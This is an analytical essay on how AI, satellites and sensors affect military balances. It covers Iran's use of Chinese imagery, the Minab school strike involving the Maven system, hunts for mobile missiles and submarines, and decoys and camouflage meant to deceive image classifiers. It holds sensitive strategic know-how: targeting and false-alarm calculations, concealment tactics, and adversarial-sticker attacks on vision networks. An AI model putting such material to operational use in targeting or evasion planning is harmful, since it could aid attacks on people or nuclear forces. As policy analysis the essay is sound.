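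Chinese satellites can therefore free a state from depending on American images, but they leave it dependent on China. Even the satellite that Iran owns seems to need Chinese help, since Johnson and colleagues report that the Revolutionary Guards operated it through another Chinese company's ground stations. The United States has tried to break these ties. Its May sanctions also covered Chang Guang, which runs the Jilin satellites. According to VOA, the company collected images of American and allied bases at Iran's request. But American officials were still complaining about Chinese images after the July attack.

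Ukraine had a similar problem in 2025, when the Trump administration temporarily suspended its access to satellite images that the US government had bought. A weaker state can thus get much of what it lacks from a stronger state or its companies, but only while they are willing to supply it. Pakistan might obtain Chinese images of India this way, but it could hardly count on Chinese images of China's own forces, or on American images during a crisis with the United States.

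### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States entered the war with its own AI targeting system and far more satellites than Iran. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) describes how Project Maven grew from a tool for searching drone video into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data with detailed maps. The American company Palantir builds the system, and Central Command had it before the war. In March, Klare could only infer that the military had used it against Iran, but later reporting on an internal investigation describes how Central Command staff relied on it.

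Israel had used AI against Iran the year before. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped sift large amounts of data when choosing people and sites to attack. Both countries therefore had software that a poorer opponent would struggle to match, and the aircraft and missiles to act on its results.

The number of targets they struck is a poor measure of what the software achieved, because it mixes newly found targets with sites that analysts had listed years earlier. The war's best-known targeting error came from one of those older listings. On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least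 123 children.

The Pentagon had not released its findings when Bloomberg described them in September, so the details come from officials who spoke to reporters. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), explains why the error was not corrected. American intelligence had classified the site as military years before. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

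Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Erfan's headline names only AI as the cause, but the article also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to the office that was supposed to protect civilians. On this evidence, people, not the software, had classified the school as a military base and failed to correct the classification, and others then trusted the software to catch the mistake.

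In both arguments, data tend to count as usable once a state has collected and analyzed them. In Minab, the United States had done so, but the result never reached the people choosing targets. A state with many agencies and databases may have more such gaps than a smaller one, so more data does not always mean better target lists.

Old lists also go out of date faster than one might expect. Suppose a military has a list of 1,000 fixed sites, 2 percent of the correct entries become wrong each year, and nobody updates them. After seven years, the time between the analyst's note and the strike, about 130 entries would be wrong (1 − 0.98⁷ is roughly 13 percent). Software could find many of these errors by comparing every entry with recent pictures, but if it only helped staff work through the list faster, it would lead them to the wrong sites sooner.

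The United States and Israel, which had better sensors and software, still did far more damage than Iran. By early March they had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a far heavier loss than the damage Iran did to bases. But their attacks did not destroy Iran's ability to fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on April 8 that the campaign had made the Iranian military "combat-ineffective for years to come", but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that American intelligence considered many Iranian military facilities partially or fully operational. Iran was still firing ballistic missiles at American bases in July.

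### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is more relevant here because both states have nuclear weapons. It lasted four days and, according to Perry World House, quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. But there is much less evidence about AI and satellites in this conflict than in the Iran war, and most of it comes from officials with an interest in how the public judged the result.

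Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni of the Indian Army said later that year that the army had used AI to combine intelligence from many sensors. The head of India's space agency said on May 11, the day after the ceasefire, that at least ten satellites were working around the clock for the country's security. India therefore probably used AI analysis and its own satellites in some form, but these statements don't establish that either changed the outcome of an attack.

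The main claim about outside support is that China supplied Pakistan with information. Ashok Kumar, who headed a research group under India's defense ministry, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that China had helped Pakistan adjust its satellite coverage of India before the fighting. In July, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, said that Pakistan had received "live inputs" from China about Indian positions. As evidence, Singh said that during talks between the two militaries, Pakistani officers had mentioned a particular Indian weapon that was ready for use. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called suggestions of outside support factually incorrect.

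Even if Singh described the talks accurately, they would show only that Pakistan knew about the weapon. It could have learned this from a Chinese satellite, its own radar, intercepted messages or a spy. Chinese help is plausible because the two countries are close military partners and China has hundreds of suitable satellites. But the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Iran used Chinese images. In Iran's case, American officials linked specific pictures to a specific attack, and the US government sanctioned named companies.

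If China did help, Pakistan narrowed a gap in satellites by relying on a third country, much as Iran did. India could not close a gap with China this way, because China would not supply images of its own forces. India would have to rely on its own satellites or on American and European suppliers. A state's access to data may therefore depend as much on which rival it faces as on its wealth.

### Bases, ships and nuclear forces

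An air base is much easier to target than a hidden nuclear weapon because it never moves. Ships are harder to target than air bases. An hour after a satellite photographed it, a carrier moving at 55 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 9,500 square kilometers. MizarVision could follow carriers from one picture to the next and infer the position of the *Lincoln* from a patrol aircraft, but a missile crew would need much more recent information. Unlike carriers, mobile launchers can also hide under trees or in tunnels.

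The Associated Press counted strikes that caused damage but not missiles that missed, so its figures cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Iran also did not need every attack to succeed, because it could attack a base again a day or a month later. In July, it made three separate missile attacks on Muwaffaq Salti within 24 hours. A state that tried to disarm a nuclear-armed rival could not spread its attack over six months, because the rival could retaliate after the first day.

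Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack that began the war or to retaliate for it. The United States and Israel could therefore leave much of its missile force intact without risking a nuclear strike on a city. Against North Korea, the same result might leave several nuclear missiles ready to fire. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in 2025, but India aimed its strikes at militant sites, air bases and air defenses. The fighting did not test whether either country could find the other's nuclear launchers once they had left their bases.

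## Whether AI analysis can find hidden missiles and submarines

Iran could aim at air bases because they never move, but nuclear forces survive mainly by hiding. The argument that AI narrows military gaps and the argument that it widens them both assume that better analysis can find those hidden forces. No country has tried to destroy a rival's mobile nuclear missiles or missile submarines, so the evidence comes from hunts for conventional missiles, partly declassified Cold War records, and models.

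### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. An American-led coalition made about 1,500 air strikes against the launchers in 43 days. Its aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official American survey of the air war, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which had the same infrared and radar signatures as launchers.

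Skeptics have long cited this failure as evidence that mobile missiles are safe. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, consider it a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. The coalition had barely prepared for the hunt and had not identified Iraq's launch sites and hiding places when the war began. The United States had studied Soviet mobile missiles for years. Iraq also sent orders to its crews by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a government would control nuclear missiles this way, because orders would travel slowly and a first strike could destroy the landlines.

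A Scud also weighed less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile so heavy that it could use only certain roads. The coalition hunted Scuds with aircraft carrying conventional bombs, whereas a nuclear missile would arrive sooner and could destroy a launcher without a direct hit. Coalition pilots took few risks to find Scuds because the missiles were inaccurate and had no nuclear warheads, but a government that feared a nuclear attack on its cities would accept far more risk.

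Some of these differences matter less for weaker states. North Korea has many missiles much smaller than the SS-25. It could also use couriers, as Iraq did, if it accepted slower retaliation, although Long and Green point out that any delay would give American aircraft more time to search.

Later wars have only partly settled the question. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, fifteen American agencies and commands mapped likely launch areas, roads and hiding places, but no Scuds appeared, so nobody learned whether the preparation would have worked. In June 2025, Israel found Iranian launchers and claimed to have destroyed 120 of them, a third of Iran's prewar force, according to CSIS. That figure may be too high, as the claims of 1991 were, but Iran's attacks did shrink, from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in the next ones.

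Israel had prepared for years by infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling attack drones into the country, so software was only partly responsible for the success. If the claim is accurate, about 240 launchers still survived. That result was useful against conventional missiles but would have been disastrous against nuclear ones.

### Signals, satellites and drones

American efforts to find Soviet mobile missiles relied heavily on intercepting radio transmissions. An SS-25 launcher traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and at least one security vehicle, which probably communicated with one another and with headquarters. Satellites that received the same transmission from different positions could locate its source only to within several kilometers. Analysts could locate the launcher more precisely if its crew reported reaching a coded location and earlier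 deployments had shown which site the code meant.

According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency cited by Long and Green, the United States aimed to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. How close it came is still secret, and censors blacked out the history's two pages on the agency's contribution. Long and Green infer some success from other sources, including a Russian officer who was relying on Western press reports, so the public evidence is suggestive but thin.

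American sensors have improved since then. Long and Green describe the RQ-170, a stealth drone that entered Iranian and Pakistani airspace undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. They also describe ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and a system developed in Iraq that combined intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a phone in real time.

AI methods for finding mobile missiles work best after years of watching where launchers usually go. But Bracken (2020) points out in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. In a war, crews might use places they had never visited in an exercise, and a machine-learning system trained on their peacetime habits could send searchers to the wrong places.

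In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) modeled modern sensors' coverage of North Korea. According to Loss, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones outside North Korean airspace and four inside it could together watch about 97 percent of the road network continuously. The drones would carry imaging radar and radar that detects moving vehicles.

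Fifty evenly spaced passes a day would leave gaps of about 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour to travel 19 kilometers. The drones would fill those gaps on all but 3 percent of the road network. If 50 launchers were spread at random over the network, there would be about a 78 percent chance that at least one was on that unwatched 3 percent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Crews who knew which roads the drones could not see might also go there deliberately.

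North Korea is an unusually favorable case for finding hidden missiles. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that their results cannot be applied directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China (cited in Ludvik, 2017, *Article Review 88*). China has about 80 times the area of North Korea, so matching the model's drone density would take about 640 drones. An attacker could concentrate on the regions around missile bases, but it would still have to keep its drones from being shot down over a country with strong air defenses.

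Satellites have become much cheaper, which makes this part of the model easier to achieve. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites of the 1980s and 1990s with Planet's SkySats. A SPOT satellite cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 meters. A SkySat costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a meter. Planet's 21 SkySats, which together cost about half as much as one SPOT, can photograph a place six times a day on average. Planet plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes.

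### Recognizing a launcher

Lieber and Press treated a launcher as exposed if a sensor covered the road it was on. Loss objected that a sensor can detect a launcher without identifying it. The Scud hunt failed largely because pilots found plenty of vehicles but attacked the wrong ones. Loss also doubted that machine learning could solve this problem, for technical reasons, some of which have held up better than others since 2019.

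One concern was that launchers are so rare in training pictures that a network could score well by never reporting one. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, a network that labels every vehicle "not a launcher" is right 99.9 percent of the time. Developers can largely avoid this problem by penalizing missed launchers more heavily during training and measuring the share of launchers found instead of overall accuracy. They also need fewer labeled examples if they use the foundation models that Chernavskikh describes.

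Loss also argued that sharper images could make recognition harder, because a program could not discard irrelevant detail. This is no longer a good general objection, because modern neural networks learn which details to ignore and can process images with millions of pixels. Loss cited a theorem that no algorithm can outperform all others on every possible problem. The theorem is correct, but a military needs a program that works on one problem, and the theorem does not limit how well a program can recognize missile launchers.

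Loss also doubted whether AI could infer a vehicle's purpose from its appearance or apply its skills to unfamiliar problems. General-purpose models have since become much better at reasoning about pictures, but they still got a fifth of the answers wrong in Epoch AI's furniture test, where nothing was deliberately hidden.

Other objections remain strong. Some images do not contain enough information to identify a vehicle. If a tanker truck and a covered launcher produce the same radar return, no program can tell them apart from that return alone. A military also cannot measure how well its software would find a rival's launchers in a war without fighting one, though it can test the software on its own vehicles and on pictures of the rival's parades and exercises. Good results in a simulation may not carry over to a war, especially if the rival has changed how it hides its launchers.

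### False alarms in ordinary traffic

As in the search of a million image tiles, most alerts would be false even with an excellent system. Suppose 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, and a system detects 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It would flag 99 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be right.

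Analysts could check the alerts, but if each check took five minutes, 100 analysts would need about 55 minutes to get through all 1,098. In that time, a launcher could move 37 kilometers, and analysts could lose track of it unless a sensor had kept following it.

Looking at each vehicle more times can greatly improve the result if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one look doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. The table shows this case and a less favorable one, in which 300 of the 999 false alarms come from tanker trucks that look like launchers on every sensor every time.

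| When the system reports a launcher | Launchers found | False alarms, independent errors | Correct alerts | False alarms with 300 lookalikes | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one positive look | 99 | 999 | 9% | 999 | 9% |
| If both of two looks are positive | 98 | 10 | 91% | 305 | 24% |
| If all three of three looks are positive | 97 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 300 | 24% |
| If at least two of three looks are positive | nearly 100 | 30 | 77% | 315 | 24% |

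If errors are independent, the last rule gives the attacker a 97 percent chance of finding all 100 launchers, with about 30 wasted attacks. With the lookalikes, most alerts are still wrong no matter how many times the system checks. The tanker trucks of 1991 resembled launchers in both infrared and radar, so combining those two sensors would not have distinguished them from launchers.

A single cause can also make the system miss several launchers. If five of the launchers were in tunnels, cameras and radar would miss them on every pass. The attacker's chance of finding the whole force would then fall from 97 percent to zero, even if the system recognized every launcher in the open.

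Combining different kinds of information is more promising than collecting more images of the same kind. A tanker truck may look like a launcher on radar, but it is unlikely to exchange coded messages with a missile headquarters. Bracken expects no single technology to make mobile missiles easy to track. The improvement would come from combining drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and other sources, with AI directing the search and identifying targets. These sources would probably be less useful in North Korea, which has fewer connected phones and cameras than richer countries.

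Maps can also reduce false alarms. Long and Green note that analysts can rule out roads and terrain that a very heavy launcher cannot use. If this let them ignore 90 percent of the other vehicles, the single-look system would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 999, and half its alerts would be correct. A military might achieve this through patient mapping, without improving its image-recognition software.

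An attacker could avoid much of the search by following each launcher from the moment it left its garrison. This would require almost continuous coverage. If a system had a 99 percent chance of keeping track of each launcher through any given hour, it would lose just over half the launchers within three days (0.99⁷² leaves about 49 percent still tracked). It would then have to search for the lost launchers in ordinary traffic.

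### Listening for submarines

Radar and cameras are of little use for finding a submerged submarine because seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so navies mainly use sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but the pulse can reveal the searcher's position.

Passive sonar worked very well against early Soviet missile submarines. The US Navy built a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which used a layer of deep water where sound can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The network provided a submarine's approximate location, and American submarines and aircraft then closed in. Soviet submarines also had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get within range of the United States, so the Americans knew where to wait. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided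 at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following.

Lieber and Press write in their Belfer Center brief that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. The Soviet Union regained some security in the 1970s with *Delta*-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines there, and the water was too shallow to have the deep layer that carries sound over long distances.

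Civilian experts misjudged some of this contest because so much of it was secret. The physicist Richard Garwin considered it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail an entire fleet for long. Yet Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that his fleet could have done serious damage to Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. Secrecy also limits the case that submarines are vulnerable today. Ludvik points out that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War evidence, which cannot establish how easy modern submarines are to find.

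Machine learning can help sonar operators pick out a faint submarine from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the maximum detection distance follows a simple rule:

r ∝ √(S / (N × T))

where r is the distance, S is the power of the submarine's sound, N is the power of the background noise, and T is the lowest ratio of signal to noise at which the sonar can recognize the submarine. Better software lowers T. Halving it would increase the distance by 41 percent and double the area that each sensor covers. Real oceans bend and reflect sound, so actual distances vary greatly with depth, temperature and the seabed.

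Doubling the area each sensor covers may not be enough if that area is small. Suppose a sensor can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometers away. Searching 10 million square kilometers of ocean at once would take about 32,000 sensors, and software that doubled each sensor's coverage would reduce this to about 16,000. An attacker would still have to install and maintain them all, and would probably have to do so without its rival noticing.

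The same improvement is much more dangerous to a noisy submarine. CSIS describes China's Type 094 submarines as "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian ones. If this means 100 times the sound power, the formula implies that the same sonar could hear them from ten times as far away and search 100 times as much ocean. American submarines could therefore remain much harder to find even if both countries had equally good sonar software.

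Geography adds to China's problem. The German broadcaster DW reports that controlling the route to the Pacific through Taiwan and the surrounding islands would give Chinese submarines direct access to deep water, where they would be a more credible second-strike force. China has installed radar, sonar and chains of buoys in important sea areas and developed an AI system for detecting submarines. Western military experts doubt that the system is an immediate threat.

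The US Navy is developing similar tools. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy tested AI-powered sonar during the summer 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (Naval Today, 2026) describes the system as quick to retrain, which could be valuable because background noise differs from one sea to another and new submarines make different sounds. A test in an exercise is still weak evidence that a navy could follow several quiet, uncooperative submarines for weeks.

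In most recent assessments, experts doubt that submarines will become easy to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered better detection. That gain was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) finds that, for now, physics makes submarines hard to detect.

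Fetter and Sankaran are more open to the possibility that several technologies together could allow persistent tracking of submarines as well as mobile launchers. They also expect these technologies to offer new ways to protect nuclear forces. The skeptical forecasts are uncertain, both because of the Cold War record and because AI might greatly speed up research on undersea sensors, a possibility OpenAI's paper raises. Sound would still fade with distance, but faster research could make a forecast meant to cover decades out of date much sooner.

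### Searching with underwater drones

Drones could carry sonar closer to submarines, but moving through water takes a lot of energy. The power needed rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a battery-powered drone that doubles its speed can travel only about a quarter as far. A nuclear-powered submarine can move fast for weeks, although doing so makes it noisier. A submerged drone also cannot use ordinary radio, and it may lose its target if it surfaces to report.

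*Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution as saying that "basic problems of physics" limit how far and fast underwater drones can go and how much they can communicate at a distance. These problems have contributed to slow progress in the United States. Boeing's large Orca drone has been delayed by about five years, and another American drone, Manta Ray, may take a decade to become operational. AI can make a drone less dependent on instructions, but it cannot give the drone's battery more energy or let the drone send a detailed report over a long distance underwater.

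Drones might do better waiting near a port and following a submarine as it leaves, much as American submarines did in the Cold War. This could particularly endanger Britain and France, which have so few missile submarines. But the defender would know where to look for the drones and could use its own sensors to clear the area before a submarine sailed. Stefanick (2025) judges that the geography and physical conditions of the oceans make new technology more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over an extended time.

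### How much an attacker has to find

Whether better detection is enough depends on the attacker's goal. A disarming strike must be nearly certain to destroy every weapon because, as Loss argues, even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, an attacker would need to find, track and destroy each one with a success rate of about 99.9 percent, assuming independent outcomes. Against 20 launchers, it would need a rate of 99.5 percent.

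Damage limitation has no such threshold. Meeting the goal of destroying 50 to 75 percent of Soviet mobile missiles would have fallen short of a disarming strike, since at least a quarter of the force would have survived. But against 100 launchers, destroying 75 percent instead of 50 would cut the number of survivors from 50 to 25, even though the chance of destroying all of them would remain practically zero.

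An attacker could also try to block orders to the weapons it failed to destroy. Long and Green cite a report that American intelligence once found a way to stop the Soviet high command's orders from reaching its missile forces, submarines and aircraft, though Moscow apparently fixed the weakness. Blocking those orders could make a search that found 75 percent of the weapons much more valuable, but it would add another step that the attacker could not safely test.

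The states with the most sensors are in the best position to attempt either kind of attack. In 2020, Bracken wrote that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in tracking moving targets, but with different priorities. The United States was looking for missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere. China concentrated on ships and aircraft, and Russia on disrupting NATO's ability to send forces to Eastern Europe. North Korea and Pakistan had been slow to recognize the danger to their own mobile missiles.

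Lieber and Press conclude in the Belfer Center brief that better weapons and sensors are widening the gap between stronger and weaker nuclear-armed states. For mobile launchers, their conclusion fits the evidence from North Korea better than the evidence from Russia or China. It can hold even if detection is imperfect, because finding most of a small force may be enough to limit the damage from retaliation. Ludvik expects that great powers can keep highly survivable forces if they are willing to pay for them, but thinks smaller regional powers might be unable to keep up.

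## Whether hiding and deception can keep up

A smaller nuclear power may be unable to afford hundreds more launchers or a fleet of quiet submarines, but misleading the attacker could be a cheaper way to protect its missiles. AI can help with deception, so a weaker state might keep its missiles safe without matching its rival's satellites or software. The two states would then be almost equally secure despite their unequal capabilities.

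### Geist's case for a thicker fog of war

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) makes the fullest case for this view. Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, starts from a long record of failed predictions that computers would make war transparent. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force expected that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on Earth. Yet in July 2026, after months of war, Iran was still firing ballistic missiles at American bases.

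Geist argues that faster computers cannot remove the causes of these failures, one of which is unreliable data. Reviewing Geist's book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) explains that analysts who distrust some of their data need a theory about which data to ignore, and that this theory has to come from outside the data. For example, analysts who wrongly believed that a country never moved its missiles by day would discard true daytime sightings, however many they received.

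Another cause is the amount of computation. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 similar trucks twice, and they move in between. There are 20!, or about 2.4 billion billion, ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the other. Good methods can find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility. But matching three or more sets of observations at once is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

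Lin points out that this limit applies to the worst case, and that ordinary cases may be much easier. A program can also compute an approximate answer, which might be good enough for damage limitation but not for a disarming strike. And the attacker needs to find only the launchers, not everything on the battlefield. The computational argument is therefore weaker than the one about unreliable data, although a clever hider would try to create hard cases.

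The hider has an advantage because a state can test countermeasures on its own forces, while its rival has to plan an attack without knowing what those countermeasures are. Militaries planned deception haphazardly in the past. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) propose "fog of war machines" that would use a state's data about its own forces to plan deception automatically. Generative adversarial networks, which can make artificial training pictures for the seeker, could also make false signals for the hider. It would be enough for these signals to make the real data impossible to interpret, even if they convinced no one of a particular lie.

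Another review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, in *Insight Turkey*, quotes his conclusion that states will have to seek security by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". It also criticizes the book for saying little about regions such as South Asia, where the weaker state would have far less money for deception than the United States or China.

### Decoys and the weapons they absorb

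Decoys can be very cheap. In August 2022, a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the replicas and transmitted their positions. The official had an interest in making the decoys sound effective, but even a few wasted missiles would have cost more than many wooden replicas.

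A disarming strike is harder to defeat with decoys, because the attacker may have enough weapons to hit the decoys as well as the launchers. In the earlier thought experiment, state B has 20 launchers, and state A has 200 missiles and a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher it attacks. Suppose B adds decoys that look exactly like launchers, and A fires no more than one missile at each target.

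| B's decoys | A's sensors | Targets left to attack | Average number of surviving launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One kind | 20 | 1 |
| 180 | One kind | 200 | 1 |
| 380 | One kind | 400 | 10.5 |
| 380 | A second kind rejects 90% of decoys | 58 | 1 |
| 3,800 | A second kind rejects 90% of decoys | 400 | 10.5 |

The first 180 decoys save no launchers, although they force A to use its whole arsenal. With 380 decoys, A can attack only half the targets, and B is safer than before A had AI. Decoys therefore work best against an attacker that is already short of weapons. This is why, in Milne's model of an American strike, China needed only half as many decoys as real launchers to save some of its missiles.

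The last two rows show why combining several sensors is a serious problem for the hider. A wooden replica may look right on camera but wrong on radar or a heat sensor. B then has to build ten times as many decoys or make each one much more convincing. A good decoy of the Soviet SS-25 might have needed its own command vehicle, fuel tanker and guards. Such a decoy would not be cheap, and B would have to find crews for it. Combining sensors also burdens the seeker, which needs more kinds of them over the same place at nearly the same time. Some decoys, though, cost the hider nothing, like the tanker trucks that confused both infrared and radar sensors in 1991.

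### Camouflage and deceived image classifiers

Camouflage makes a real launcher look like something else. Laboratory studies suggest that image-recognition networks can be easy to fool. Loss cites work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who concluded that such networks "are not learning the true underlying concepts". In their best-known example, a change too small for a person to notice made a network label an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

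That experiment changed the image file, which a hider normally cannot reach. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues changed the object itself. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network misread it in every laboratory picture and in about 85 percent of video frames from a moving car. But they knew exactly how the network worked, and a person would still have recognized the sign. Neither study involved radar or military vehicles, and image recognition has improved greatly since. The two studies are good evidence that networks can fail in ways people don't expect, though they only weakly support the idea that a missile launcher could escape a military search.

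A state hiding its forces would rarely have a copy of its rival's software. But if the rival had adapted an open-weight model, the hiding state could download the same model and test its camouflage against it. The spread of open models could therefore make the weaker states that rely on them easier to deceive than a leading state whose software and training data are secret.

China's armed forces are already preparing to deceive enemy AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into enemy systems. They also practice noticing when their own machines are wrong. This training shows that China takes deception seriously, but not that its methods work.

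Paint and netting cost little, although they may slow a crew that needs to launch quickly. The seeker's main burden is collecting new training pictures each time the camouflage changes. A hider can make this harder by keeping its best camouflage out of sight until a war, but then it can't find out beforehand whether the camouflage works against the enemy.

### Movement, silence and false signals

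Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a state hiding its launchers can move them between passes. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that included Geist, expect AI to help plan these moves. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, their report describes software that would time movements to gaps in satellite coverage, direct decoys and produce fake radio traffic. If a satellite passed every 48 minutes, a launcher could travel 32 kilometers between pictures.

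Frequent movement wears out vehicles, puts nuclear weapons at risk of road accidents and makes it harder for leaders to control them. It also works less well against drones, which can stay overhead. To follow launchers through gaps in coverage, the side searching for them has to pay for more satellites or risk its drones. There is almost no field evidence about which side would do better, because no country has fully dispersed its mobile nuclear missiles.

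Emission control means limiting a force's radio and radar signals. Crews can listen for orders without transmitting, but their headquarters cannot tell whether they are alive or have received the order. Iraq accepted a similar disadvantage in 1991 when it used couriers and landlines. Silence costs the hider little money and forces the seeker to rely more on cameras and radar.

A hider can also add false signals. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI as a tool for creating false radar, heat and sound signatures that other machines will process. False sounds could help protect submarines. But the false signals have to agree with one another, because a radio message from a convoy that radar can't detect may give the deception away.

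*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a simple case from Ukraine. In December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines near the village of Lyptsi. The speakers played recorded Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Ukraine then attacked elsewhere with robotic vehicles and drones, and took part of a trench. The recordings may have helped, but so may the fact that the Russians had never faced an attack by robots alone. The trick had to work only once, for a short time, while a nuclear force might have to keep up its deception through weeks of crisis.

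There is little wider evidence on deception. Ryan and Singer found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine explored it. Successful deceptions are also more likely to become famous than failed ones, so a list of well-known cases would make deception look more reliable than it is.

### Attacks on satellites

A state could try to destroy or jam the satellites that look for its missiles. The United States, Russia, China and India have each shot down one of their own satellites. But a large fleet loses little coverage when one satellite is destroyed. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a place about six times a day, and 20 could still do so about 5.7 times. A poor state would need many expensive missiles to create a useful gap in coverage, and the debris could damage satellites belonging to countries outside the war.

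Jamming is cheaper and leaves no debris, but it works only while the jammer is transmitting and may show the seeker where to look more closely. Either kind of attack could also make the rival think a nuclear strike was about to begin.

### A race between concealment and detection

Hiding might work today and fail in ten years if detection improves faster. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race of this kind. Their subject is proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them, so the hider in their model is a government with a secret bomb program. They subtract an index of the world's ability to detect such programs from an index of the tools that help governments build and hide them:

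Relative advantage = P − D

The concealment index, P, starts at 20, and the detection index, D, starts at 50. Commercial development raises P smoothly toward a ceiling of 120. D rises in steps, because governments tend to improve inspections only after a crisis. As P overtakes D, the chance of detecting a program falls toward a minimum of 10 percent. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, assuming governments start one secret program every 20 years on average.

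| Time for concealment tools to double at first | Detection improves as in the past | Detection improves early and greatly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | less than 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

In the fastest case, better detection hardly helps, because Allison and Herzog chose numbers that keep even the improved D at or below 82, while P can reach 120. They present the index as a way to structure analysis, not as a prediction.

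The model is a poor guide to the safety of deployed missiles. Inspectors have years to find a secret program and may need to find it only once, but an attacker has to locate every launcher at the moment of the strike, and a launcher found too early can move again. Detection could also improve faster than hiding, because companies keep making satellites and image recognition better, while the hider's government has to pay for its own decoys.

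### Enough doubt to deter, too much to reassure

A state that sends false signals cannot control how its rival interprets them. If a column of decoys leaving a base looks like missiles dispersing for war, the rival may prepare to attack. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) describes a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In a radio interview about the book, aired by KBIA (2023), Geist said that faking a nuclear attack remains difficult because of how governments confirm one. Causing panic over an apparent dispersal would be easier, since the rival need only fear that an attack is coming.

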